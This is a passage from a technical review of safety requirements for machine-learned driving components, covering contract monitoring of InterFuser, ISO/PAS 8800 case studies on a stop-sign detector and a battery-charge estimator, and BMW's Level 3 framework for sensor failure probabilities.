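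Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, tested a real learned system. They work at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, and used contracts to find out which component had failed before a crash. The system was InterFuser, an existing AI driver for CARLA, on a three-lane highway with two other cars. They wrote the contracts by hand:

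- Perception locates each car in the correct lane, with an error of at most 2 metres along the road.
- Control brakes whenever the estimated gap, minus 2 metres, is no more than the braking distance plus 1 metre.
- The surroundings obey simple physics, and other cars don't cut in dangerously close.

A model checker proved that these contracts together rule out hitting a car ahead. Goyal and colleagues then ran 288 simulations and checked every contract throughout.

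InterFuser crashed in 62 of them. Just before the crash, it violated the perception contract in 58 cases and the control contract in 52, including 51 in which it violated both. Dividing the control contract further showed that InterFuser sometimes failed to brake even though its planner had detected the danger. In the three crashes without a violation by either component, another car had hit InterFuser's car while changing lanes and then dragged it along. The definition of a crash should have excluded these cases.

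A violation just before a crash didn't necessarily cause it. InterFuser violated the perception contract at some point in 169 of the 288 runs, and at least 107 of those ended without a crash. Repeating the 62 crash runs with perfect perception, as Miao and colleagues did for their scenarios, would show how many crashes perception errors caused.

The perception contract also sets no minimum detection range, although InterFuser detects nothing beyond 20 metres. At the braking rate that Goyal and colleagues assume, a car needs 20 metres to stop from about 49 km/h. At higher speeds, it cannot stop in time for a stationary car first detected at 20 metres, even if InterFuser locates that car perfectly. A contract derived from the braking distance would have to include a detection range, a speed limit or both.

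### Environmental factors that nobody listed

Conformance must hold in every environment the contract covers, so someone has to list the factors that affect the camera image. Miao and colleagues assume that experts can name the most important ones, while Hsieh and colleagues concede that engineers may not know every factor in a real system. One objection is that a network is most likely to fail in conditions nobody thought of, such as low sun reflected from fresh tar.

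The objection applies much more to conformance than to the tolerance itself. In the lane example, Δ is 0.4 metres in both fog and sunshine, because the calculation doesn't include the appearance of the road. Physical factors do change Δ, but they act through a few quantities that engineers can measure. If stronger gusts raise w from 0.1 to 0.15 metres, Δ falls to 0.2 metres, and ice has a similar effect by making each correction smaller. If a visual factor is unlisted, the tolerance is still valid, but engineers no longer have evidence that the network meets it.

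Once engineers have a list of environmental factors, they can calculate where the contract holds. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this for an aircraft that lands by camera. In its simulations, the environment consists of the brightness of the light and the angle of the sun. An algorithm builds a contract from sample images and checks whether the aircraft is certain to settle close to its planned approach path. If not, the algorithm narrows the range of light conditions and tries again. The resulting operational design domain (ODD) follows from the aircraft's behaviour. The method requires a fixed number of measurable factors, which a city street does not have.

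Engineers also need to test a named factor at less than full strength. Ghalan and colleagues calculated how far fog would shift the steering of a network trained in clear weather. The average shift was 69% of the tolerance in full fog, but 101% for images blended 41% of the way from clear to foggy. For low sun, it was 37% at full strength and 187% at 60% strength. They have not yet driven the simulated car in these intermediate conditions. The car left its lane in full fog and full low sun even though the calculated shift was within the tolerance, so an average over the whole route evidently misses some failures.

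They also tried to create fog with a standard formula. The result looked reasonably similar to the simulator's fog, but the network reacted to it far more strongly, so they abandoned the formula. Engineers therefore have to reproduce a factor's effect on the network as well as its appearance to people.

The proof that InterFuser's car could not crash also depends on how other drivers behave. In 146 of Goyal and colleagues' 288 simulations, other cars broke one of the proof's assumptions about the surroundings, for instance by cutting in too closely. The proof didn't apply to those runs, regardless of how the car's perception performed.

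Astorga and colleagues suggest checking the network's outputs against the contract on roads where extra sensors can measure the true position. A test car with precise positioning could do this over long distances, and a factor that nobody had listed would show up as a cluster of violations. This works only for factors that the car encounters, and only if somebody investigates what the violations have in common.

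## Two published applications of ISO/PAS 8800: a stop-sign detector and a battery-charge estimator

Perception contracts come from research groups that could choose their own methods, but a supplier who has to convince a carmaker is more likely to start from ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to trace each safety requirement on a learned component to its source, such as a requirement on the surrounding system, and to justify the refinement. Two publications from 2025 apply it to a neural network that finds stop signs in camera images and another that estimates a battery's charge.

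### From missed signs to three requirements

Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, worked through the stop-sign detector for the British standards body BSI in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025). The detector is an illustration, not a product, and the example goes only once through a process that engineers would normally repeat many times.

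*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the same detector to explain AMLAS, York's method for assuring learned components. AMLAS has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage adds evidence to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The derivation starts from the vehicle:

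1. Safety engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful human driver.
2. They take into account how many stop signs a car passes in 1,000 miles, which gives the allowed probability of missing any one sign.
3. From the camera's frame rate and the decision software, they work out in how many frames the detector has to find each sign.
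4. From the car's top speed and worst-case braking, they work out how far away the sign can be when the car needs to know about it.

Hawkins gives no figures for the first three steps, so a reader can't check whether the result follows from them. The result is three requirements:

- Missed signs: the detector finds a stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
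- False detections: where there is no stop sign, the detector reports one in less than 1% of frames.
- Position: the detector places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The limit on false detections uses the wording of Paterson and colleagues. In the BSI version, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, that would allow a false stop sign in 98% of frames. Even the 1% limit allows a false detection every 3.3 seconds on average at 30 frames per second, so the decision software has to ignore isolated detections.

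These requirements are the guarantee of a contract, and the assumption is the operational design domain (ODD) plus a condition on the images. The car can check the image condition while driving, because a conventional pre-processing step can reject images that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera. The vehicle can then go into a safe state.

### One score in place of three requirements

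The requirements refer to metres on the road, but the network outputs boxes in an image. Hawkins therefore replaces all three with a single requirement that the detector's mean average precision for stop signs be at least 0.90. The detector must meet this minimum across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

Engineers calculate average precision roughly as follows:

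1. Collect the detector's boxes from all test images and sort them by the confidence that the detector gave them.
2. Count a box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a labelled sign reaches a threshold, often 0.5.
3. For each correct box, calculate the precision at that point in the list, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct.
4. Add up these values and divide by the number of labelled signs. A sign that the detector never found adds zero.

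*A Ranking-based, Balanced Loss Function Unifying Classification and Localisation in Object Detection* (2020) gives an example with four objects. If the correct boxes are the 1st, 3rd, 6th and 10th in the list, the precision values are 1.00, 0.67, 0.50 and 0.40, and the average precision is 0.64. Mean average precision is the average over several classes and, in some benchmarks, also over several IoU thresholds. Hawkins applies this metric to a single class and doesn't state the IoU threshold.

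A detector can reach an average precision of 0.90 and still violate each of the three requirements. For example, a detector that finds 90 of 100 labelled signs and never draws a false box scores exactly 0.90, which passes. But it misses 10% of the signs, and the first requirement allows only 5%.

False detections may not lower average precision at all. If a detector drew a false box in every frame, but with lower confidence than all its correct boxes, its average precision could still be 1. Whether the car would react to those false boxes depends on the confidence threshold its software uses to accept detections. Both the missed-sign and the false-detection requirement depend on this threshold, which average precision doesn't take into account.

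The position requirement is the least satisfactory. For example, a sign might be 0.75 metres wide and 80 metres away, and the vehicle might estimate that distance from the size of the box, since a more distant sign has a smaller box.

| Error in the box | IoU | Resulting error in the sign's position |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted sideways by a third of its width | 0.50 | 0.25 m to the side |
| 10% too small in width and height | 0.81 | 8.9 m too far away |
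| 29% too small in width and height | 0.50 | 33 m too far away |

With a threshold of 0.5, all three boxes count as correct. The IoU test is much stricter than the 1.2-metre requirement sideways and far too lenient along the road. To place the sign within 1.2 metres along the road, the box's size must be accurate to within about 1.5%, or an IoU of about 0.97. For a sign 10 pixels wide in the image, 1.5% is about a seventh of a pixel. The vehicle could get the distance from a laser or a map instead, but then the camera network's score is little evidence of whether the vehicle meets the position requirement.

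Hawkins recognises that the score needs justification and requires engineers to show that the chosen threshold satisfies all three original requirements. For position, they should calculate distances from the video images and show that "an IOU that violates the mAP also violates the distance requirement". This would establish that every box the score rejects is misplaced, but a carmaker needs the converse, that every misplaced box is rejected. The box that is 10% too small passes the test even though it puts the sign almost 9 metres from its true position.

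Paterson and colleagues write that a single threshold can rarely define safe performance in practice, and they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. A composite score can also miss a dangerous error, as a scenario in *EPSM* (2025) shows. A car approaches an intersection, and its detector misses a vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while a safety score that accounts for the danger each object poses falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames.

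Engineers can easily fix this by running the detector at the confidence setting the car will use and keeping separate counts of missed signs, false signs and position errors above 1.2 metres. Mean average precision would still be useful for comparing networks during development.

### Data requirements and the choice of a network

The example treats the data as a further translation of the requirements. It gives five data requirements and describes how a dataset from German roads, with about 52,000 images and 43 classes of sign, could meet them:

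| Requirement | What the engineers did |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the vehicle's camera | Used a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Removed images of signs that the UK doesn't use |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the annotators and checked random samples |
| Each sign has the same number of examples | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs |
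| Every viable combination of conditions appears | Added synthetic images, because heavy rain was too rare |

The rule that boxes contain the whole sign matches the labelling rule for detectors whose boxes must enclose the object. None of the five requirements covers recording the distance to each sign, and without that distance nobody can test the 1.2-metre tolerance on these images.

The last requirement also demands a lot of data, because the listed conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of the 43 classes would take 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset. Some combinations are impossible, but a network needs far more than one example of each of the others. To fill the gaps, the engineers use simple formulas for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and people check random samples of the generated images. Such checks may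 not be enough, as Ghalan and colleagues' abandoned fog formula showed.

The engineers start from the object detector YOLO, with parameters from an earlier network for an autonomous truck. They train many candidates, keep those that reach the required score on internal test data, and choose one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other candidate misses fewer signs without also producing more false detections. Usually several candidates qualify, so someone still has to decide how many false stops are worth one missed sign. The engineers do not consider position errors when choosing.

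The example sets no requirement on the training loss. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a justification that the chosen AI methods can fulfil the safety requirements, which could cover the loss, but Hawkins applies this only to the type of network and some training techniques. The omission matters because *You Only Look Once* (2015), which introduced YOLO, uses a sum of squared errors as its training loss, and this "does not perfectly align with our goal of maximizing average precision". This loss gives errors in large and small boxes the same weight, although a small deviation matters more in a small box, such as the one around a distant stop sign.

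So the training loss is a poor proxy for the score, and the score is a poor proxy for the three requirements. Researchers have built losses directly on average precision, which would fix the first problem. But the basic version, one minus the average precision, ignores how well each correct box fits, so it would not help meet the 1.2-metre requirement.

### The haze test

People who took no part in development assemble the final test data. They add difficult cases on purpose, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Fog gets a test of its own, with a method from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*. It mixes each pixel with a uniform fog colour:

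new pixel = (1 − ε) × original pixel + ε × fog colour

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, at 0.5 it is half fog, and at 1 it is blank. The method then searches for the value of ε at which the network starts to fail. Hawkins reports that the selected network, Model 3b, keeps a mean average precision of 0.9 up to ε = 0.5.

This figure is best read as a demonstration of how to present such a result. DeepCert was a method for classifiers, which name the object in an image without drawing a box around it and so have no IoU. Its Model 3B sorted 32-by-32-pixel images into seven speed limits, and none of the images showed a stop sign. Paterson and colleagues call their version of the haze plot an "illustrative example".

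The method itself is useful because it can reveal differences between networks that clear-image accuracy and ordinary robustness measures miss. In the speed-limit tests, Model 3A was slightly more accurate than 3B on clear images (98.8% against 98.4%), but 3B was better above a haze level of about 0.7. An engineer who looked only at clear images would have chosen the less accurate network for thick fog. For one image, two smaller networks tolerated the same change in individual pixels, but one tolerated haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225.

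Paterson and colleagues argue that the robustness requirement is met if a haze level of 0.5 is more than the car will encounter in normal operation. Their argument requires a conversion from the haze level ε to real fog, which neither publication gives. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains. By that definition, a haze level of 0.5 on a sign 80 metres away corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. When visibility falls to 100 metres, the level at 80 metres is about 0.91, far outside the tested range. A carmaker who relied on this test would have to exclude such fog from the operational design domain (ODD). Hawkins mentions a limit on fog as one possible outcome of verification.

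A pass at 0.5 also doesn't prove that the network passes at every lower level, because testing covers only individual levels. Ghalan and colleagues found a network that did worse in partial fog than in full fog. DeepCert can prove the result for all levels up to a limit, but its speed-limit experiments included such proofs only for the two smallest networks, on 30 images.

### Ten frames of the same sign

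The first requirement allows the detector to miss a sign in 5% of frames. What the carmaker cares about is missing the sign altogether, and how often that happens depends on whether the misses occur together. Suppose the car has ten frames in which to find a sign:

| Relation between misses | Chance of missing the sign in all ten frames |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.05¹⁰, about 1 in 10 trillion (10¹³) |
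| A miss raises the chance of a miss in the next frame from 5% to 52.5% | about 1 in 6,600 |
| Perfectly correlated | 1 in 20 |

A detector in any of these rows satisfies the 95% requirement. If a car passes 200 stop signs every 1,000 miles, the detector in the last row misses ten signs over that distance, the one in the middle row misses about one every 33,000 miles, and the one in the first row practically never misses one.

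Independence is the least realistic of the three. A sign that is faded or behind a branch looks much the same from one frame to the next. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe detections at nearby times as highly correlated. The middle row uses the degree of persistence from one of their examples, in which a laser-based detector misses a car for three steps although the car is still there. Before the misses, the tracking software gives a 99.9% probability that the car exists. Afterwards, that probability is 11% if the software assumes independent misses at a rate of 5%, and 87.5% if it assumes persistent misses.

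In the car-following simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect. *The missing link* (2021) proposes that a safety case include an explicit formula connecting errors in single frames to sequences of errors. The formula can differ between conditions because rain, for example, may cause a series of errors.

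A contract for the stop-sign detector should therefore set the required detection rate per sign rather than per frame. It could require the detector to find 99.99% of stop signs in at least five frames before the car reaches its braking point. To show with 95% confidence that the detector meets this requirement, a supplier would have to test it on about 30,000 different signs without a miss, however many frames there are of each.

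### A stricter derivation for lane centring

A later case study by the York group includes duration from the start. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) consider a car that keeps itself in the centre of a US highway lane. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 31 metres per second (about 70 mph) in a lane 3.7 metres wide. The probability that it leaves its safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

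They derive from this a requirement that the error in the car's sideways position may not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Another requirement lets the software extrapolate old lane markings for at most 0.94 seconds. They convert this to 94 frames, which implies 100 frames per second, so 143 frames last 1.43 seconds. Their template for such requirements has separate fields for the context, the metric, the limit, the number of frames, the probability of failure and the confidence in the figures. These fields cover nearly everything a contract for a learned component needs, and much more than the stop-sign requirements contain.

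Translating this into numbers for training and testing raises the same difficulties. The probability of 143 consecutive errors must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. A network could meet this target while being wrong in 86% of frames if its errors were independent, but in only six frames out of ten billion if they were perfectly correlated.

Shahbeigi and colleagues choose an intermediate model, in which the failure probability grows by 5% with each frame, and conclude that the network may be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames. Multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5% larger than the one before, reproduces this figure. But from the 76th frame on, these values are greater than 1, and the last is about 27. They cannot be probabilities, so 2.7% is not a valid bound.

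They then relax the limit to 11.1%, citing other safeguards and offline tests but not showing the calculation. This gives a required accuracy of 0.889. For recall and precision, they return to 2.7% and obtain minimum values of 0.910 and 0.995.

The position requirement is that the mean squared error of correctly detected lane markings must be below "0.66 m". Mean squared error is measured in square metres, so this can't be the same 0.66 as the tolerance, which is in metres. A network that is 0.8 metres off in every frame exceeds the tolerance but passes, because its mean squared error is 0.64 square metres. The tolerance is kept at every step from the vehicle down to the network, except in this last line. Here too, engineers could test the original clause directly by searching recorded drives for any stretch of more than 143 frames with an error above 0.66 metres.

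### A battery estimate that must not be too low

A battery-charge estimator outputs a single percentage, so it avoids the problems of bounding boxes and composite scores. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues studied one at RISE, a Swedish research institute, in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). No sensor can directly measure how full a battery is, so conventional software estimates this by counting the charge that flows in and out and by using voltage and physical models. A learned estimator computes it from recent readings of voltage, current and temperature.

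Underestimating the charge is far more dangerous than overestimating it. If the battery is 95% full but the estimate is 85%, the charging system may continue for too long. Overcharging heats the battery and can break down the electrolyte, and in extreme cases it leads to thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably. Skoglund and colleagues identify gas escaping into the passenger compartment as the most severe hazard and associate it with estimates that are too low. An estimate that is too high may leave the driver stranded or let the battery discharge too deeply.

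The contract should therefore set separate tolerances for underestimates and overestimates, for instance 2 and 5 percentage points. The study sets no tolerances.

### What the monitor takes over

Skoglund and colleagues place a conventional monitor next to the network, an arrangement also called a safety cage. The monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate when acting on it could lead to thermal runaway. The network performs well in normal operation, and the monitor keeps the system safe when the network fails. The monitor is simple enough to verify with conventional methods.

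The pattern divides the contract between two standards, with the monitor under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 26262 already has a procedure for sharing a demanding requirement among redundant parts with lower safety levels. According to *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026), the procedure relies on redundancy and diversity, and engineers have to verify that the parts are independent.

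The monitor can take over a safety requirement completely only if it can intervene in every way the network can fail. This one can't. A reading of voltage and temperature may reveal that a battery is close to overheating, but a wrong estimate of 60% can look entirely plausible. Skoglund and colleagues therefore go through the typical sensor failures in ISO 26262 and leave three duties with the learned part:

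- During operation, detect an estimate that is stuck at a plausible value or that oscillates.
- In tests with known patterns, detect stuck values and constant offsets.
- Recognise inputs outside the valid range and respond to them appropriately.

A network trained only to estimate charge does none of this by itself. Engineers have to add checks around it or train it to do these things, and the study doesn't specify which.

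Another weak point of the published design is that the monitor may not be independent of the network, since both use voltage and temperature. If they share a voltage sensor, its failure can make the estimate wrong and also prevent the monitor from detecting the error. The monitor needs its own voltage sensor, or at least a comparison between several.

### Sticking one bit at a time

Skoglund and colleagues used an existing network from *Li-Ion Batteries State-of-Charge Estimation Using Deep LSTM* (Wong, Bosello and colleagues, 2021). It estimates the battery's charge from the last 300 readings, which cover about 30 seconds. At 25 °C, its average error was 1.17 percentage points. Skoglund and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the network's inputs to find out how it reacts, a method called fault injection.

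The computer stores each reading as 64 bits. One bit holds the sign, 11 hold the exponent (which sets the number's size), and 52 hold its digits. In each run, the researchers fixed a single bit of one input at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge. They did this for bits 3 to 64 of voltage, current and temperature, which makes 372 combinations. They then compared the network's estimates with those it produced from the original data.

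Voltage faults caused the largest deviations in the charge estimates, followed by current and then temperature faults. Faults in the exponent bits had the most effect, and the effect fell steeply for the less significant digits. The size of an input error did not reliably predict its effect. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the voltage or current data, but the temperature faults changed the estimates least.

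The effect also depended on how full the battery was. Fixing bit 11 of the voltage at 1 had a significant influence only below a charge of about 44%, so a test on a full battery would have missed the fault. This is because of the number format. The inputs are scaled to between 0 and 1, and for values from 0.5 to 1 this bit is already 1. For values between 0.25 and 0.5 it is 0, and changing it to 1 multiplies the reading by four, so 0.4 becomes 1.6.

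A range check would catch a reading of 1.6, since no valid input exceeds 1. It would miss the opposite fault, in which one of the highest exponent bits is stuck at 0, because this turns almost any reading into practically zero, which is within the range and represents the lowest value in the data. A network that has learned to associate low voltage with an empty battery would probably estimate too low a charge, which is the dangerous direction for an error.

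Skoglund and colleagues don't report whether the estimates were too high or too low. They use root mean squared error and absolute deviation, which are the same for an estimate 10 points too low and one 10 points too high. They also compare the estimates with the network's own earlier output rather than the battery's true charge. The network was trained and tested only on discharge cycles, but overcharging happens when the car is plugged in. They expect the results to carry over to charging, and point out that the next charge starts from the estimate at the end of a drive, even if that estimate is too low.

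The faults also differ from the sensor failure on Skoglund and colleagues' list. A stuck sensor repeats one plausible value, but in the experiment one bit was fixed while the rest of the number kept changing. The experiment shows that the network is sensitive to corrupted data. Skoglund and colleagues conclude that the monitor should detect such faults, although in their own list they assign some of them to the learned part. They leave testing the monitor to future work.

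### Enforcing the limit in training or outside the network

Neither the training nor the evaluation of this network accounted for the hazard being one-sided. Wong and colleagues trained it with the Huber loss, which penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. Newer work also uses symmetric losses; *C2L-Net* (2026), for example, trains a charge estimator with mean squared error. It reports the maximum error, which is closer to a tolerance than an average is, but like the earlier work it does not state whether that error is an overestimate or an underestimate.

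The asymmetry would be easy to build into training. If the loss grows linearly and penalizes each point of underestimation 99 times as heavily as a point of overestimation, the ideal network underestimates in only 1% of cases. Engineers could also keep the existing network and add a margin to its output. The network's root mean squared error at 25 °C was 1.57 points, so if its errors were normally distributed around zero, adding 3.7 points would reduce underestimates to 1% of cases. The raised estimate would overstate the remaining range shown to the driver, so the car should use it only for charging.

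Both methods depend on the data. The 1% figure holds only for batteries, temperatures and driving patterns like those in the training or test set, and it does not cover broken sensors. Within that 1%, an underestimate can be any size.

A limit outside the network doesn't have these weaknesses. The cells in the test data charge to 4.2 volts, and a monitor with its own voltage sensor could stop the charging slightly above that, whatever the network estimates and even if nobody foresaw the cause of the error. But the monitor doesn't make the estimate more accurate. If the network is often wrong, the monitor will interrupt charging often, and drivers will complain. So the two approaches work best together, with training to make errors rare and a monitor to stop the worst ones from causing harm. The contract for the network should also limit how often the monitor has to intervene.

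The battery is a favourable case because a cheap sensor measures a quantity close to the hazard. No comparable sensor exists for stop signs. Hawkins suggests using the car's GPS position to judge whether a stop sign is likely, but a map can be out of date and won't include temporary signs at roadworks. Miao and colleagues' correction for lane keeping also works outside the perception network, but it relies on a second network.

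Monitors for perception exist, but they are much weaker than a voltage limit. *TRIM* (2026) tries to use a detector's internal activity to recognise when the detector is about to miss an object. It can give some warning up to 1.5 seconds ahead. At the setting that catches 95% of the failures, its best version also raises a false alarm in 76% of the frames without a failure, which is too often for a car to brake at every alarm. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of monitors a major bottleneck. They propose letting the monitor use the network's output, which such designs normally forbid, and derive conditions under which this remains safe.

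## BMW's Level 3 system: from fixed tolerances to failure probabilities

If no simple monitor can catch a network's mistakes, the contract must specify how often the network may make them. BMW faced this problem with Personal Pilot L3, an option for the 7 Series that drove the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Drivers in Germany could take their hands off the wheel and temporarily turn their attention to something else, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023). They had to take over when prompted, but until they did, nobody was watching for perception errors.

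Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the system's development and regulatory approval in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. Werling works at BMW, and the co-authors come from two engineering firms and the Technical University of Munich. One of their first examples is a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most 1 metre along the road. They argue that no current perception system can meet this with "probability 1", because intensive testing will always turn up violations. Engineers following ISO 26262 are expected to resolve every error they find, which works for a programming mistake but not for a network that misses one pedestrian in several thousand. The contract therefore needs an allowed violation rate as well as the distance and error limits.

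Werling and colleagues warn that they made their examples somewhat less realistic, particularly in the numbers, to keep them clear. The rates below therefore illustrate the method and don't describe BMW's actual car.

### From injuries to a violation rate

The framework requires the car to injure fewer people per hour than human drivers do in the same conditions. In the example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers divide this budget among hazard scenarios, which are traffic situations in which the wrong behaviour could hurt someone. For a short event, the calculation is:

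injury rate = rate of the scenario × chance of wrong behaviour × chance of a collision × chance of an injury

In one scenario, a car has stopped halfway between two lanes. The vehicle in front steers around it, and the BMW has to notice the obstacle and brake. This happens once every 50 hours. If the BMW doesn't react, it will certainly hit the car, and one such collision in ten is fatal. With a budget of one fatal accident per billion hours, the allowed chance of not reacting is

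10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one in two million. The violation rate now follows from harm to people, much as the lane-keeping calculation derived Δ from the width of the lane.

Some scenarios don't need a requirement. A tree falling just in front of the car is so rare that engineers can accept the risk even if the car never reacts. In other cases, the planned sensors can't achieve the calculated rate. Werling and colleagues give automatic lane changes as an example and advise leaving them out.

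### Two sensors out of three

One failure in two million is too demanding for a single network, so the framework uses a camera, a lidar and a radar, each with its own neural network for tracking objects. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three request it. It therefore still stops if only one sensor misses an obstacle, and doesn't stop if only one reports an obstacle that isn't there. The real system uses a slightly more complicated version of this design.

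Suppose engineers record 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, and the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Simple division would give the first sensor a miss rate of zero, which 1,000 encounters can't justify. Werling and colleagues instead use

estimated rate = (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

This is the average of all possible miss rates, weighted by how well each explains the data, if every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand. The estimates are p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. (A later example in the paper rounds the same fractions to values ten times too small.)

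The car fails to brake when at least two sensors miss the pedestrian. If the misses are independent, the probability is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

Each of the first three terms covers one pair of sensors. An encounter that all three miss belongs to every pair, so these terms count it three times, and the last term removes the two extra counts. With the estimated rates,

p = (2 + 3 + 6)/1002² − 12/1002³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

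or about one in 91,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the combined system, engineers would need roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure, about 100 times as many.

The result is an average. At 95% confidence, the upper limits for the three sensors are about 3.0, 4.7 and 6.3 misses per 1,000 encounters. Putting those into the formula gives 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, almost six times the average.

### What a common cause does to the result

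Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if one sensor missing an object doesn't make another more likely to miss it. Werling and colleagues give the counterexample of radar and lidar, which both sometimes have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background and so may miss it together.

The table adds a common cause that makes two sensors miss the same pedestrian, and leaves the independent misses as they were.

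| How often the common cause occurs | Chance that the car fails to brake | Chance of not seeing the common cause in 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 in 91,000 | – |
| 1 in 100,000 encounters | 1 in 48,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 encounters | 1 in 9,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 encounters | 1 in 990 | 37% |

A common cause that occurs once in 10,000 encounters makes the system ten times as likely to fail, and the test that produced the original figure would probably not reveal it. A correlation of 0.0045 between the second and third sensors' misses, where 0 means they are independent, is enough to double the failure probability.

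Researchers dispute whether real sensors are independent enough. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, also rely on a majority of subsystems to avoid testing for more than a billion hours. They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but they treat missed objects and false detections as separate kinds of error and argue that the sensors are still likely to be approximately independent within each kind.

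Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested the assumption on networks that classify small images. Even when the networks had different training data, architectures and starting values, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.60. At that correlation, the second and third sensors in the voting example would both miss about one pedestrian in 680. Special loss functions could reduce the average correlation to zero, but in these preliminary experiments they also made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit worked better, but not well enough to achieve the promised reduction in test data. A camera and a radar differ much more than two views of a digit, so 0.60 is probably too pessimistic for a car, but a correlation of less than a hundredth of that would be enough to cause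 trouble.

Faults outside the networks can also affect several sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that freezes or delays data before the car combines it, and calibration errors that shift positions while every sensor still appears to work normally. In the simplified BMW design, the three channels appear to share an estimate of where the car's lane is. If that estimate is wrong, all three could correctly locate an obstacle but wrongly conclude that it is in another lane. Werling and colleagues leave this error out of the example for simplicity, noting that the lane estimate combines camera, map and GPS data.

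### How the framework looks for dependence

The first measure is to make shared failures less likely. Engineers train the three networks on separate datasets and check the training tools for errors that could affect them all. They also measure performance separately for each hazard scenario, since a stationary obstacle can be difficult for several sensors at once. (A contract can go further and set a different violation rate for each situation.)

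Next, they look for conditions that influence the sensors. Experts list the candidates, and test drivers vary them on a track. In the example with the car between two lanes, the candidates are its position, its angle, the BMW's speed and rain. A team first makes 100 test runs, changing one factor at a time, and finds that the angle has no significant effect. It then tests all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each, for a total of 96 runs, and finds that the angle does matter, especially in combination with speed.

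Werling and colleagues generated the data for this example from a formula in which the angle has no effect at the lower speed and a large effect at the higher speed. In the first 100 runs, they varied the angle only at the lower speed, so they could not have found the effect. Similarly, a supplier who tests rain only in daylight and darkness only in dry weather could miss a problem that occurs only when it rains in the dark.

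The engineers then draw a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability that depends on its causes. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and makes the road slippery. Late detection and long braking distances therefore tend to occur together, and a calculation that treated them as independent would underestimate the risk. The engineers keep even a weak factor in the diagram if it affects several sensors. They can also check whether the errors that remain after accounting for all known factors are correlated, and include that correlation in the model.

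These methods work much better for ordinary measurement errors than for complete misses. Every encounter provides a detection distance, but if three sensors have 0, 1 and 2 misses in 1,000 encounters, at most one encounter can include a miss by more than one sensor. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that dependence is hard to estimate from such rare events. When they can identify a common cause, they split the data and estimate the miss rates with and without it. Otherwise they assume independence, citing the different sensor types and separate training data as support.

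Unlisted factors are also a problem for the detection distances. In one example, the known factors explain about 48% of the variation in a sensor's detection distance (on a logarithmic scale), and the simulation treats the rest as independent noise. If some of that remaining variation comes from an unlisted factor that also affects another sensor, the simulation's results will be too optimistic unless the engineers notice the correlation between the sensors' remaining errors.

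### How many failure-free tests a violation rate needs

Suppose a component violates its contract with probability p in each test and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than p, a component with that rate must have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so

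n ≈ 3/p

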